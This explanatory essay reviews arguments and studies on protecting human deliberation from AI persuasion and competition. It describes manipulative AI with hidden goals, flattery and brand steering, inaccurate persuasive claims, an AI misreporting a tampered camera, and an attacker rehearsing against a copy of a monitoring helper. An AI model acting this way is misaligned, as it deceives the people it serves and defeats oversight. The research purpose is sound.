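The attacker can't find a message that will, on average, push the AI's estimate in a direction the attacker chose, because the AI already allows for the message's effect on Paul.

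For example, suppose there is a 30% chance that Paul would endorse a certain constitution after good deliberation. Left alone, he says yes 90% of the time if he would endorse it and 10% of the time if he would not, so a yes raises his AI's estimate to 79%. A rival then sends him a message that raises those chances to 95% and 75%. Paul is now far more likely to say yes, but his AI accounts for the message's effect, so a yes raises its estimate only to 35%. A no lowers it to 8%, and the average of the two estimates, weighted by the probability of each answer, is still 30%.

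The rival failed to get its conclusion adopted, but it did damage, because Paul's AI can now learn much less by listening to Paul. A rival that settled on its constitution years ago has no such source of guidance to lose. And if the AI gives little weight to Paul's agreement, it is overruling him because it thinks he isn't himself, which is an uncomfortable power for an AI to have.

Christiano noted that reality is more complicated: nobody has defined the ideal process of deliberation, an AI that defers to Paul does not simply treat his opinions as evidence, and an attacker may know things about other people that Paul's AI does not.

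### How would a filter treat a change of heart?

Wei Dai asked how the filter would handle a patient attacker. He imagined telling his own AI to talk with Christiano in Dai's name, perhaps for years. The AI would try to make Christiano adopt some ideology and spread it to his friends, while keeping the chance of detection low. Each exchange could look like an ordinary conversation about right and wrong. Dai wanted an example of what Christiano's AI would say about one of these messages.

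He guessed that the filter might compare each message with what an uncompromised Dai would say, and flag anything unusual. But people also change their minds honestly. If Dai reached an unexpected moral view by his own thinking, his AI might warn him that Christiano's AI would flag it if he mentioned it, and that he could be blocked. People would then keep their most surprising ideas to themselves. In Dai's view, moral progress would depend more on which views the filters treated as normal than on what people thought.

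A bad filter could also become permanent. Anyone who proposed a correction might be trying to weaken the filter for an attack, and the people relying on it would have no trusted way to find out.

Christiano replied that he would rather have the AI look for the reason a message is misleading than filter messages by modeling the speaker. That works well when the AI can find the reason, such as when someone lies about a factory's output and the AI can check the figures. Dai was worried about a false step in a philosophical argument, which both Christiano and his AI might miss because nobody knows which kinds of reasoning reliably lead to moral truth. An attacker wouldn't need to know this to persuade people with the argument.

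### When manipulation looks like honest argument

Christiano worked through a simple attack of this kind. The attacker's AI drafts several replies that an honest person might give and sends the one that moves the target furthest towards the attacker's conclusion. None of the replies needs to contain a lie, but their small effects add up over the conversation.

A defender can sometimes detect the pattern. Suppose each honest reply pushes Paul one way or the other at random, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one unit. An attacker who always sends the most effective of three such replies pushes him 0.85 units per reply on average, or about 8.5 units after ten replies. Ten honest replies would typically move him about 3 units in either direction, and would move him as far as the attacker did less than 1% of the time.

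This calculation assumes that honest conversation wouldn't, on average, move Paul towards any particular conclusion. If the attacker's conclusion is correct, honest replies will also move him towards it. His AI has access only to the replies he receives, not the drafts the attacker threw away, so it can't tell whether the replies persuade him because the attacker selected them or because they give good reasons.

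Suppose Paul wants to know what life is like under the rival's constitution, and the rival passes on ten sincere letters from citizens. Paul learns a lot if the rival chose the letters at random, but almost nothing if it picked the most favorable ten out of ten thousand. He can't find out which it did by reading the letters more closely.

Christiano argues that this problem arises only when the right answer depends on something that other people know but Paul and his AI do not, or when Paul wants to defer to a process that includes other people. Such cases are common in deliberation, since people discuss moral questions largely because others have lived differently and noticed different things.

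He proposed putting off such discussions. During the most dangerous years, people would tell their AI not to treat the words of untrusted outsiders as evidence about what is good, and return to the hard questions afterwards. His main worry was that people might refuse to wait, keep arguing on the internet and tell their AI not to protect them. He was less worried that they might wait and then find that communities no longer trusted one another.

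### Steering people without messages

A rival might influence deliberation without saying anything. Christiano imagines tiny machines that people can't see and have no concept of. When people ask themselves whether they are in control, safe from harm and free to deliberate as they wish, they answer yes because everything they can observe looks normal. Meanwhile, computers built from these machines steer them, perhaps by slightly biasing events in the brain that people thought were random, so that more people choose to make paperclips.

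Christiano at first expected this to be a severe problem, but he now tentatively thinks that people can cope if their AI is as capable as whatever is steering them. To corrupt deliberation, the machines must eventually affect something people can describe and care about, such as how they make choices. An AI could then point out that a long series of supposedly random events all favoured paperclips, even if it couldn't explain the machines. People who deliberate well would also learn about the machines in time, so the AI can consider what they would then say about who was in control.

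Getting the AI to report what it knows is a harder problem, as in the example of the diamond and the tampered camera. An AI that gives only the answers people would infer from their own instruments will report that all is well even when the camera has been tampered with. Developers could make this worse by rewarding AI for making people look safe, because faked camera images can look safer than any real place. People's sense that they are thinking freely is therefore weak evidence that they are.

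### Isolation

People could avoid many of these problems by talking to others only under strict controls, but Christiano thinks they may not accept the drawbacks. As Finnveden put it, people want to stay in touch with the rest of the world without going insane.

Isolation is especially harmful for people whose purpose is to deliberate, because it can keep out arguments that would correct their mistakes. If a society had isolated itself while most of its members accepted slavery, it would have protected them from manipulation, but it might also have kept out the arguments that would later have changed their minds.

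Persuasive AI could also isolate people who never chose it. A commenter on Christiano's work asked how Alice could know whether Bob, or Bob's AI, was deliberating in good faith or trying to manipulate her. If she can't know, small groups of people who trust one another can still deliberate, but nobody outside will believe what they learn. Christiano agreed that people who deliberate by talking to each other give competitors an opening, and that for groups the line between deliberation and competition is not clear-cut.

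How much isolation people need depends on how well AI persuasion works and how well milder defences work against it. Researchers have begun to measure both.

### AI against debate champions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted about it with an AI or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was an AI or a human. The table shows how much each kind of persuader shifted participants' agreement, compared with a control group who chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

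| Persuader | Shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 10 |
| AI | about 13 |

The 56 elite debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. Most then returned for two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place, but the AI still beat them by about 4 points.

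The AI's main advantage seems to have been volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' pace and length, the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. A filter that accepts only short messages at a human pace could therefore offer some defence without judging their content. People would still face something like a coached debate champion, and the coached champions in the study moved people by nearly 10 points.

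Earlier studies mostly measured beliefs rather than behaviour, according to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues let participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, while AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

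Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When participants in the fourth experiment received a new £1 bonus after about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on their gifts.

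This is fairly good news for people who plan to deliberate for decades, since they have time to recover from a single conversation. A rival would gain more by asking them for something they can't take back, such as a signature on a permanent treaty. The rival would lose much of that advantage if people waited several months after hearing the case for an irreversible decision before they decided, provided the rival could not keep talking to them in the meantime.

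### Does the truth have an advantage?

Persuasion would be less worrying if true conclusions were much easier to argue for than false ones. The largest study so far gives little reason to think they are. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a version of which appeared in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk with 19 AI models about 707 political issues, then checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

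Changes that made the models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Telling a model to rely on facts and evidence raised its average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. But with one version of GPT-4o, the checkers rated 62% of claims accurate under this instruction, compared with 78% under others. In the settings the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, AI moved people by 15.9 points, and about 30% of its claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

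The inaccurate claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The number of claims did predict persuasion. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that true and false claims were associated with about equally large shifts in participants' views. Participants were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied when more of the claims were false.

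A perfect fact-checker might therefore protect people less than they hope. In the most persuasive settings, the AI made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which about 6.6 were inaccurate. Across the instructions the researchers tried, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. If that relation is causal, deleting every inaccurate claim would reduce the 15.9-point persuasive effect by about 2 points. Exposing the inaccurate claims might reduce it more, since that could discredit the AI.

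These studies used policy proposals, which have no agreed right answer, so they can't directly compare persuasion towards truth with persuasion towards falsehood. Conspiracy theories allow a better comparison. Hackenburg and colleagues cite experiments in which AI talked people out of such theories and others in which it talked people into them. People may still come to believe what is true over years of discussion, but true claims evidently don't have a decisive advantage in a short conversation.

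The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues also tested Christiano's attack. At each turn, a second model predicted how persuasive each of at least 12 possible replies would be, and the AI sent the one with the highest score. This added about 2.3 points to the effect of open models, which anyone can download and modify, but only about 0.6 points to that of leading commercial models. With this method, a small open model became at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, so a rival would not need an expensive system. Tailoring arguments to the individual added at most 1 point.

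### Warnings and alerts

A simple warning can help people resist AI persuasion. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested one in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Some participants first read that developers and users can prompt AI to persuade or manipulate, and that it may present only one side of an issue. All participants then talked with an AI that argued for a political position. Those who read no warning moved about 8.4 points towards the AI's side, and the warning cut this movement by about 48%. Telling people which side the AI would argue for added no significant protection.

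The warning did not significantly lower people's general trust in AI. But a person can resist persuasion by ignoring good arguments, and Orchinik and Rand leave open whether warnings also reduce helpful persuasion. They caution that warnings may work differently on factual beliefs.

The timing of a warning may matter too. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) had 150 people plan a trip and research a work presentation with a chatbot that used manipulative tactics such as flattery and favouring a brand. Without protection, people accepted 71.7% of the recommendations the chatbot steered them towards. Those who saw an alert from a separate AI at the moment of manipulation accepted 53.7%. Briefing people beforehand had no significant effect, and neither did alerts that required a written response. With only about 30 people in each group, the experiment could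 easily have missed a moderate benefit from either.

People rarely noticed the manipulation. Four fifths of participants never flagged a manipulative message, and those who received the successful alerts did not flag significantly more. Noticing manipulation is not enough to prevent it from working, either. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe an earlier shopping experiment in which people correctly recognised that an assistant was steering them and still often chose the product it promoted. They also cite a controlled test in which live monitoring helped people tell true statements from false ones but could turn them away from accurate information when the monitor was wrong.

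### An AI helper on the target's side

The experiment closest to Christiano's proposal gave people an AI adviser of their own (*LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026). 120 people each made four decisions while talking with an AI: whom to hire, which files to share with a coding assistant, which business strategy to present and which fund to invest in. In two of these decisions, the AI had a hidden goal, such as getting the weaker candidate hired. In half of the conditions, a second AI read the conversation and privately warned the person of possible manipulation.

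The manipulative AI succeeded 65.4% of the time when people had no helper and 30.4% when they had one, even though the helper was a weaker model than the attacker. In simulations where AI models also played the decision-makers, attackers succeeded 34.7% of the time without a helper, 13.5% with a weak helper and 10.8% with a helper as capable as the attacker. These results support Christiano's claim that a defender can recognise manipulation, and suggest that it can do so with less skill than the attacker. But the attackers were ordinary models following instructions and had not been trained to get past a helper.

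Helpers also raised false alarms. When the AI was honest, people with a helper were 8.6 percentage points less likely to make the decision the AI rightly recommended. Helpers prevented manipulation 35% of the time, so if a prevented manipulation and a lost piece of good advice matter equally, a helper does more good than harm only when at least about one conversation in five is manipulative. In some cases, losing the advice did little harm. For instance, people who were wary of sharing a whole folder often offered the specific files instead.

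The false alarms are relevant to Dai's objection. In the hiring task, the helper too often flagged an honest discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering. It also protected people least in this task, where the 19-point reduction was not statistically significant. In the investment task, it reinforced some people's fear of the worst outcome and described an honest adviser's interest in average returns as potentially manipulative. How much risk to accept for a higher average return is partly a question of values, so the helper was influencing the values it was supposed to protect. Unlike moral questions, all four tasks also had a better answer that the researchers knew in advance.

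### Longer campaigns, deeper values and equal helpers

These experiments mostly measured a single conversation, while a rival could talk to people for years. Suppose each conversation moves someone $d$ points, and a proportion $r$ of any shift remains by the time of the next conversation. After many conversations, the total shift approaches:

$$\frac{d}{1-r}$$

In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that roughly 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. If each conversation moves a person 10 points and 40% remains after each month, monthly conversations would build up to about 17 points, and weekly conversations to more than 50. These estimates are probably too high, because people who have already moved have less room to move further, and they may get bored or suspicious. But because effects could accumulate, we can't infer much about the influence of a companion or tutor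 that somebody talks to every week from how the effect of a single conversation fades.

Deep values could be harder to change than opinions about policy, because people build their lives around them, but they could also be easier to change when the question is unfamiliar. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among participants who knew less about the issue (7.0 points, against 5.4 among those who knew more). Few people know much about governing space or designing new kinds of minds. If AI persuades mainly by supplying many claims, it might also favour values that many facts can support over values that rest on a few intuitions that are hard to put into words.

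No experiment here gave human targets a helper as capable as the attacker. The simulations gave one to AI models playing the targets, but Wachowiak and colleagues found that any single AI model was a poor stand-in for a real person. Even with an equal helper, the simulated attacks succeeded about one time in nine. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 68% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker with a copy of the helper could also rehearse against it and keep only the approaches it failed to catch.

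The helper's developer would also have influence. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that a helper might be more suspicious of some value systems than of others. Hackenburg and colleagues add that companies could favor one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if everyone has equal access to those models. If two rivals had equally persuasive AI, their skill might cancel out, but any advantage that comes from the values themselves or from the company that supplies both sides would remain.

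## Do some values win competitions even if every AI is aligned?

If some values give their holders a competitive advantage, giving every side equally capable, fully aligned AI would not remove it. In a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith sets aside the alignment tax and asks whether people who care about leisure, beauty and the welfare of the weak could still lose to rivals who care about none of these. He also suggests that competition might wear away adequate reflection on what is good.

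This worry predates today's AI. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson argued that selection will eventually determine how settlers at the edge of explored space behave, whatever the first settlers wanted. Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) described how competition could keep producing complex, intelligent organisation while gradually eliminating every kind of being we care about. In one of his scenarios, minds transfer more and more of their functions to efficient specialised programs until nobody conscious is left.

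### Races that everyone wants to stop

Carlsmith thinks people often confuse a disadvantage built into good values with negative-sum competition, which leaves every participant worse off than an agreement they could have made. For example, two countries that fear each other may both build huge arsenals, though both would rather have small ones and spend the money elsewhere.

A race to settle space could work the same way. Suppose two actors compete for 100 galaxies, and either can travel faster by burning 40% of the resources in each galaxy it reaches. If only one of them does this, it reaches every galaxy first. The table shows how many galaxies' worth of resources each actor ends up with.

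| | Rival travels slowly | Rival burns |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberating actor travels slowly | 50 each | Actor 0, rival 60 |
| Deliberating actor burns | Actor 60, rival 0 | 30 each |

Each side does better by burning, whatever the other does, so without an agreement both end up with 30 instead of 50. A rival that wants to make paperclips needs galaxies to make them from, so it too would gain from a binding agreement to go slowly. Carlsmith is optimistic about avoiding many such races, because nobody wants the waste and better technology may make it easier to trust commitments. He admits that coordinating is hard in practice.

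### A rival that likes the race

A rival with power-maximising values, which prizes growth and resource consumption for their own sake, is harder to deal with. Carlsmith calls these values "locust-like", though he later regretted the label. Such a rival would burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one perhaps 1% faster. A paperclip maximiser would find that as wasteful as people would.

A rival that burns galaxies to travel 1% faster eventually overtakes an actor with a head start, just as a faster probe eventually overtakes one launched fifty years earlier. The actor could keep up by burning galaxies too, but it would then have nothing left to use once it finished deliberating.

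The rival wants to burn galaxies, so no agreement will get it to stop, but it might accept a deal about territory. In the example above, if both sides burn, the rival consumes 50 galaxies and the deliberating actor is left with 30 galaxies' worth of resources. If they instead agree that the rival can have 60 galaxies and the actor can settle the other 40 slowly, both are better off, so even this contest is partly negative-sum. But the actor could have had 50 by agreement with a paperclip maximiser, and it must be able to defend its 40 after the rival has burned its 60.

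Carlsmith concedes that his example is "a little cheat-sy", because he can choose, from all possible values, the ones that cause the most trouble. Real competition may never produce a pure power-maximiser. But he thinks it could push values in that direction, because people who come to value money or power for its own sake may gain an edge over those who want it only as a means.

### Can the first to arrive keep what it finds?

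A conflict is defence-dominant if holding resources costs much less than seizing them. A commenter on the talk, probably Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, put about an 80% probability on space conflict being defence-dominant in most respects. He estimated that leaving power-maximisers unrestrained would therefore lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation. The arithmetic works if people lose nothing when defence is dominant and everything when it isn't:

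$$0.8 \times 0 + 0.2 \times 1 = 0.2$$

His main reason is that things in space are far away and expensive to reach quickly. Whoever gets somewhere first can spend a small part of its resources on defence, and an attacker would have to spend far more to dislodge it. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes a related argument. An invading ship has to slow down at its destination, so it must carry fuel for braking, and it takes more energy to get that fuel up to speed in the first place. If a ship travels three times as fast as its exhaust, the basic rocket equation (which ignores relativity) says it needs this much mass at the start of braking for every tonne that comes to rest:

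$$e^{3} \approx 20 \text{ tonnes}$$

A missile that crashes into its target needs no brakes, so destroying a distant settlement is cheaper than capturing it.

The physics is far from settled. *SPACE-WARFARE-ANALYSIS*, an anonymous web page, lists nine objections to one argument for defence-dominance, including that laser beams spread out over intergalactic distances. The commenter on Carlsmith's talk himself said that the most efficient structures in space might be too large to dodge an attack, in which case defenders would have to build less efficient ones. He also left vacuum decay out of his estimate. Vacuum decay is a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state, which would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. He thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that it is possible to cause one. Greenblatt noted that an actor with very few resources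 might then be able to destroy everything unless somebody policed all of space.

Defence-dominance also protects whoever arrives first, even if that is the power-maximiser. A rival that burns galaxies to travel faster could hold each galaxy it reaches as easily as anyone else could. The 20% estimate therefore seems to assume that burning galaxies adds little speed. There is some reason to think so, since nothing can go 1% faster than a ship already travelling at 99.5% of the speed of light. Carlsmith says he isn't an expert on the physics, but he is surprised by how confidently people tell him that defence will win.

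### Rivals who never notice a cost

Deliberation can also be a disadvantage without a race through space. Carlsmith suggests that agents who reflect less may have an advantage even when they are making mistakes by their own standards. Suppose the cheapest way to run factories involves digital minds that suffer. An actor that investigates whether they suffer would then pay for a gentler method. A rival that never investigates would keep using the cheaper one, even if it would be horrified to learn of the suffering.

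In this case the two sides may care about the same things, and the rival gains only because it has not thought about what it is doing. That makes the disadvantage easier to remove than most, since someone could show the rival the evidence. But deliberating can put people at a disadvantage even when it is going well, because whenever they discover that something they do is morally harmful, they may have to give up some of their competitive strength to address it.

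Some rivals know the downsides of competing ruthlessly and don't mind them. Many people refuse to lie or steal even when it would help them win, but a paperclip maximiser would not refuse. How much this puts people at a disadvantage depends on how often breaking the rules works. If trading partners can tell who keeps promises, honesty may be profitable. Carlsmith thinks a hundred years of history is too small a sample to show which political systems are most competitive, though some people take comfort from the success of liberal democracies. A tyranny run by AI might work better than past tyrannies did.

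### Value drift

Christiano's list of possible failures includes value drift over generations, and Carlsmith adds that a rival indifferent to drift can avoid using the resources that others put into preventing it. A rival with a fixed constitution only has to check its successors against the original. A deliberating actor has a harder job, because it wants its values to change in response to good arguments but not bad ones. It has to judge each change on its merits, which takes time.

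Small reductions in growth like this compound over time. If an actor and its rival start with equal resources, and guarding against drift lowers the actor's annual growth rate by half a percentage point, the actor will have about 38% of their combined resources after a century.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge pointed out another disadvantage in a December 2025 keynote at a workshop in San Diego. A probe sent to a galaxy billions of light years away can exchange only a few messages with home over many billions of years, so it mostly has to think for itself. If its makers expect its values to diverge from theirs, they gain nothing by sending it. Millidge concludes that a power can spread only as far as it can keep its successors aligned. This limit doesn't apply to an actor that doesn't care what its successors want.

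The indifferent rival's founders may not get what they wanted either, since their distant descendants could be pursuing something else. But the deliberating actor would still have lost the territory.

### Threats to destroy what others value

In Christiano's example of a threat, aligned actors hold 99% of the resources and care only about what happens to that 99%. An unaligned actor with the other 1% threatens to destroy the 99%. The unaligned actor might gain much more than 1% if the aligned actors give in, and a great deal might be destroyed if they refuse.

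How much it can gain depends on what would happen if talks failed. John Nash, who devised the strategy-stealing proof for Hex, also proposed a standard rule for dividing things by agreement. Each side counts its gain over what it would have without a deal, and the two sides choose the division that makes the product of their gains as large as possible. If failed talks leave everyone with what they already have, there is nothing to gain and the majority keeps its 99%. But if failed talks would destroy everything, both sides start from zero, and the majority's percentage share $x$ is:

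$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x} \; x\,(100 - x) = 50$$

Under this rule, an actor with 1% of the resources gets half of everything because it is willing to destroy the rest.

Christiano expects the influence of powerful agents to depend mostly on their relative power, since they can divide or exchange resources and large coalitions can outcompete small ones. He isn't sure of this, because nobody understands bargaining very well yet. He suggests studying how bargaining would work in practice and trying to influence it. Others have less reason to threaten a majority that is known never to give in, but an actor might still carry out a threat to make its next one more believable.

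### Gambling with the world

An ordinary gamble does not change an actor's expected share of the future. If an actor with 1% of the world's resources bets everything on a double-or-nothing coin toss, its expected share is still 1%. Christiano is concerned about gambles that harm everyone if the actor loses.

He considers a new technology with a 50% chance of destroying the world. People would prefer not to use it, but an AI that cares only about its influence relative to others would use it happily, because a destroyed world doesn't count against it. Suppose the technology works and gives the AI ten times as many resources. Starting from 1 unit against the humans' 99, it would then have:

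$$\frac{10}{10+99} \approx 9\%$$

Christiano considers this one of the more serious problems on his list. People must either take the same risk or find another way to offset the AI's advantage. The AI also has a reason to look for dangerous technologies, since its rivals won't use them.

An actor can have a reason to gamble even if it wants the world to survive. If a destroyed world counts as worth nothing, the AI's expected share still rises from 1% to nearly 5%, while the humans' expected share falls from 99% to about 45%. The humans bear almost all the loss because the AI started with so little. A small human group devoted to its own constitution would have the same reason to gamble, so an actor's recklessness depends partly on how much it already has.

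### Goals that are easy to combine

Actors with simple, explicit goals may find it easier to cooperate. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips and one whose goal is to make staples could pool their resources and build a single AI that makes both in agreed proportions. People who are still deciding what they want can't write down such a compromise. They would have to run the joint venture together and keep negotiating its purpose, which is slower and gives them more to disagree about.

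Christiano suggests that such people could hold a lottery for control of the venture, so that it doesn't have to serve several groups' goals at once. Suppose two groups have 60 and 40 units of resources and can produce 120 by pooling them. They draw lots, with a 60% chance for the larger group and 40% for the smaller, and the winner gets everything. On average, the groups get 72 and 48 units, a fifth more than they had, without having to agree on how to use the resources.

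The groups can avoid staking a whole civilisation on one draw by holding separate lotteries for different ventures. With a hundred equal ventures, the smaller group will nearly always win between 30 and 50. Christiano also suggests that people could cooperate now and compensate one another later, once they understand their own values better. He thinks the problem is mainly short-term and that actors who want to cooperate will be able to do so in the long run.

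### Could competition produce good values?

Millidge doubts that fierce competition would reduce everything to power-maximising. Plankton, for example, compete intensely for sunlight in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no single species has replaced all the others. When one species becomes very common, others gain by specialising against it, which erodes its advantage. Similarly, if one AI starts to take over, the rest have a reason to band together to stop it.

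Millidge also argues that competition created human kindness. People who cooperate can defeat people who fight alone, so evolution favoured affection and friendship, along with anger at those who cheat. He thinks societies of AI systems might develop something similar for the same reasons, if they have roughly equal power, remember how others have behaved and expect to deal with them again.

The earlier race for galaxies shows why repeated dealings matter. If it happens only once, each side does better by burning. Now suppose there is a probability $\delta$ of another race after each one, and anyone who breaks the agreement can never make another. Keeping the agreement pays if:

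$$\delta \ge \frac{60-50}{60-30} = \frac{1}{3}$$

AI systems might cooperate better than people, because they could remember every betrayal and perhaps read one another's minds. But Millidge also lists reasons his conditions might not hold. One AI could become far more powerful than the rest, or AI systems could merge. They might also be clever enough to calculate exactly when betrayal would benefit them, so they wouldn't need general rules such as "never steal".

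Several commenters on the keynote thought Millidge was confusing useful behaviour with valuing something for its own sake. Someone who cooperates only because it is useful will betray an ally as soon as it stops being useful. One commenter wrote that he doesn't care whether such cooperation survives, because it isn't real friendship. Another pointed out that corporations have reputations and make agreements, but a world containing only corporations would be dead. A third said that people have mostly been kind to those of similar power, and that their treatment of other animals is not encouraging. One critic responded to the hope that competition tends to produce goodness by saying that no force does so systematically.

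Millidge mostly agreed with that last criticism. He replied that competition can produce goodness, and did so in human evolution, but doesn't always. He still thinks many kinds of competition may lead to cooperation, though that cooperation might not include people.

Even if he is right, this is limited comfort for people who want to deliberate. Competition might produce AI societies with recognisable friendship and justice, but those values would have come from selection, and people's conclusions could still have no effect on the outcome.

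### Life among power-maximisers

Carlsmith questions how bad a power-maximising world would be. Building spaceships and fighting one another would require its inhabitants to be highly intelligent, and they would keep learning. If any mind that can model itself is conscious, the world would contain a great deal of consciousness. It might also be as varied as a rainforest, with new strategies constantly replacing old ones.

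He is less hopeful about other good things. He doubts that beauty is just efficient design, as some people think, because he doesn't find missiles very beautiful. Cooperation might survive because it is useful, but kindness to the weak probably wouldn't, because they have little to offer in return. He suggests people might feel about this world roughly as they feel about nature today, which some admire and others find horrifying. He thinks a world of unlimited competition is likely enough to be very bad that people shouldn't simply let it happen.

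A member of Carlsmith's audience suggested that AI systems might compete to give people what they want, as companies in a market do. Carlsmith replied that markets serve customers in proportion to their money, so if power-maximisers have most of the money, the market will mostly serve them.

### Values and unknown facts

All these disadvantages begin with something about the actors' values or habits, but their size depends on facts that nobody knows yet.

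| Disadvantage | What causes it | What determines its size |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to burn galaxies | Wanting to use them later | How much speed burning buys; whether settlers can defend what they hold |
| Noticing moral costs | Willingness to reflect | How often the cheapest method does hidden harm |
| Moral limits | Refusing to do certain things even to win | How well others can detect and punish cheating |
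| Guarding against value drift | Caring what successors want | How reliably AI can preserve or check values |
| Threats | Caring about things others can destroy | How powerful agents bargain; how cheap destruction is |
| Recklessness | Having more to lose, or caring more about survival | Whether technologies exist that are both useful and catastrophic |
| Harder coordination | Not yet knowing what one wants | How well lotteries and later payments work |

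Only two of these disadvantages come from deliberation itself. People who settled on a constitution tomorrow could stop looking for moral costs and would find it easier to write down a compromise. But they might still refuse to lie or risk destroying the world, and they would still care about what others could destroy.

Agreements can help with some of these problems, but they help least against a rival that wants the waste itself. Carlsmith therefore thinks the best futures would require people to restrain power-maximisers, although restraining rivals is also seriously dangerous. If defence-dominance holds and burning galaxies adds little speed, people may need to restrain rivals much less. But they may not find out before the first probes leave, and the commenter who thinks defence-dominance is 80% likely would still want safeguards while it remains uncertain.

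## Do firms, states and individuals keep human judgement in charge when rivals do not?

The strategy-stealing argument is about what people could do with aligned AI, but they may not do it. Handing a decision to AI is often easier than making it, and a rival does not need to defeat people who give up their decisions voluntarily.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that ordinary competition could end human influence even if nobody intends it, no AI seizes power and no rival imposes a constitution. In their scenario, people could go on debating their values for centuries, but their conclusions would gradually stop affecting anything.

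### Why economies and governments serve people

People influence large institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think people may get more influence from the fact that economies and governments have always needed them to function. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

Farmers, drivers and baristas help supply a cup of coffee because they are paid wages, and the customer can buy it because she earns a wage too. In the United States, about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. If AI did the work, money would by default stop going to workers, and firms would have less reason to make what workers want.

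Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Their need for educated workers and motivated armies gave them reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs people to staff his police, and they can refuse an order. Rentier states, which live on oil revenue or similar income, depend less on their citizens. Their rulers can buy the loyalty of elites and the army, and citizens who pay no taxes take less part in politics. AI could make every government as independent of its citizens as a rentier state is, and could also supply police who never refuse an order.

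Culture has also depended on people. A belief that ruins the communities that hold it tends to disappear with them, but this limit would no longer apply if AI systems could create and spread ideas among themselves. Kulveit and colleagues give the early and fairly harmless example of "Sydney", a moody persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these texts became training data for later models. Other companies' models can now reproduce the persona after a few lines of prompting.

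### One reasonable step at a time

A firm that keeps strict human oversight has to compete with firms that let AI make faster and better decisions. Governments face similar pressure from other governments. Individuals have less reason to spend years learning a skill that AI may soon have, which leaves fewer skilled people and gives employers another reason to use AI.

As in the race for galaxies, each party can gain by doing something that leaves everyone worse off if they all do it. Suppose each of ten firms gains 5 units by replacing its staff with AI, but each firm that does so makes the owners of all ten lose 1 unit each, perhaps because the government has less need to listen to anyone. Each firm is 4 units better off if it replaces its staff, whatever the others do. But if all ten do so, each gains 5 units and loses 10, which leaves it 5 units worse off than if none had.

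The firms would do better to agree not to replace anyone, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could easily reach or keep such an agreement. Companies that profit from AI can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. The more money a restriction costs them, the harder they will try to get around it. If only some countries restrict AI, the most powerful economies may be the ones whose citizens have the least influence.

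Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxed AI companies to pay everyone an income, people would depend on the state for their living, and the state would no longer need their taxes.

The loss could be hard to notice because people might be getting richer at the time. If people owned 99% of all wealth, and their wealth doubled while the whole economy grew tenfold, their share would fall to about 20%. Most of them would probably still feel that things were going well. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In their more extreme scenario, AI systems compete with people for land and energy until people can no longer afford necessities.

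### Institutions with aims of their own

Christiano raised a related concern in 2019 that some values will have an advantage if it is easier to build effective institutions for them than for others. Large groups of people may be much more effective when they pursue something they can measure. A hospital, for example, can measure waiting times more easily than whether its patients go on to live well.

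He expects a crude version of this problem to correct itself, because a company that cared only about this quarter's sales would eventually lose to a more patient one. He worries instead about institutions that pursue some generalised form of a short-term measure, such as a company that patiently maximises its market share over centuries.

Still, Christiano thought institutions were much weaker than people and would probably remain so in the medium term. A company with 10,000 employees may be much smarter than any one person, but mostly because its employees and shareholders have allied themselves with it, and it uses most of its influence to pay their wages and dividends. When companies behave antisocially, it is usually because influential people want the money. Bureaucracies can drift from what any individual wants, but they are not very good at defending themselves or gathering resources.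 Markets are even worse at defending themselves and rely on the people who benefit from them to do it.

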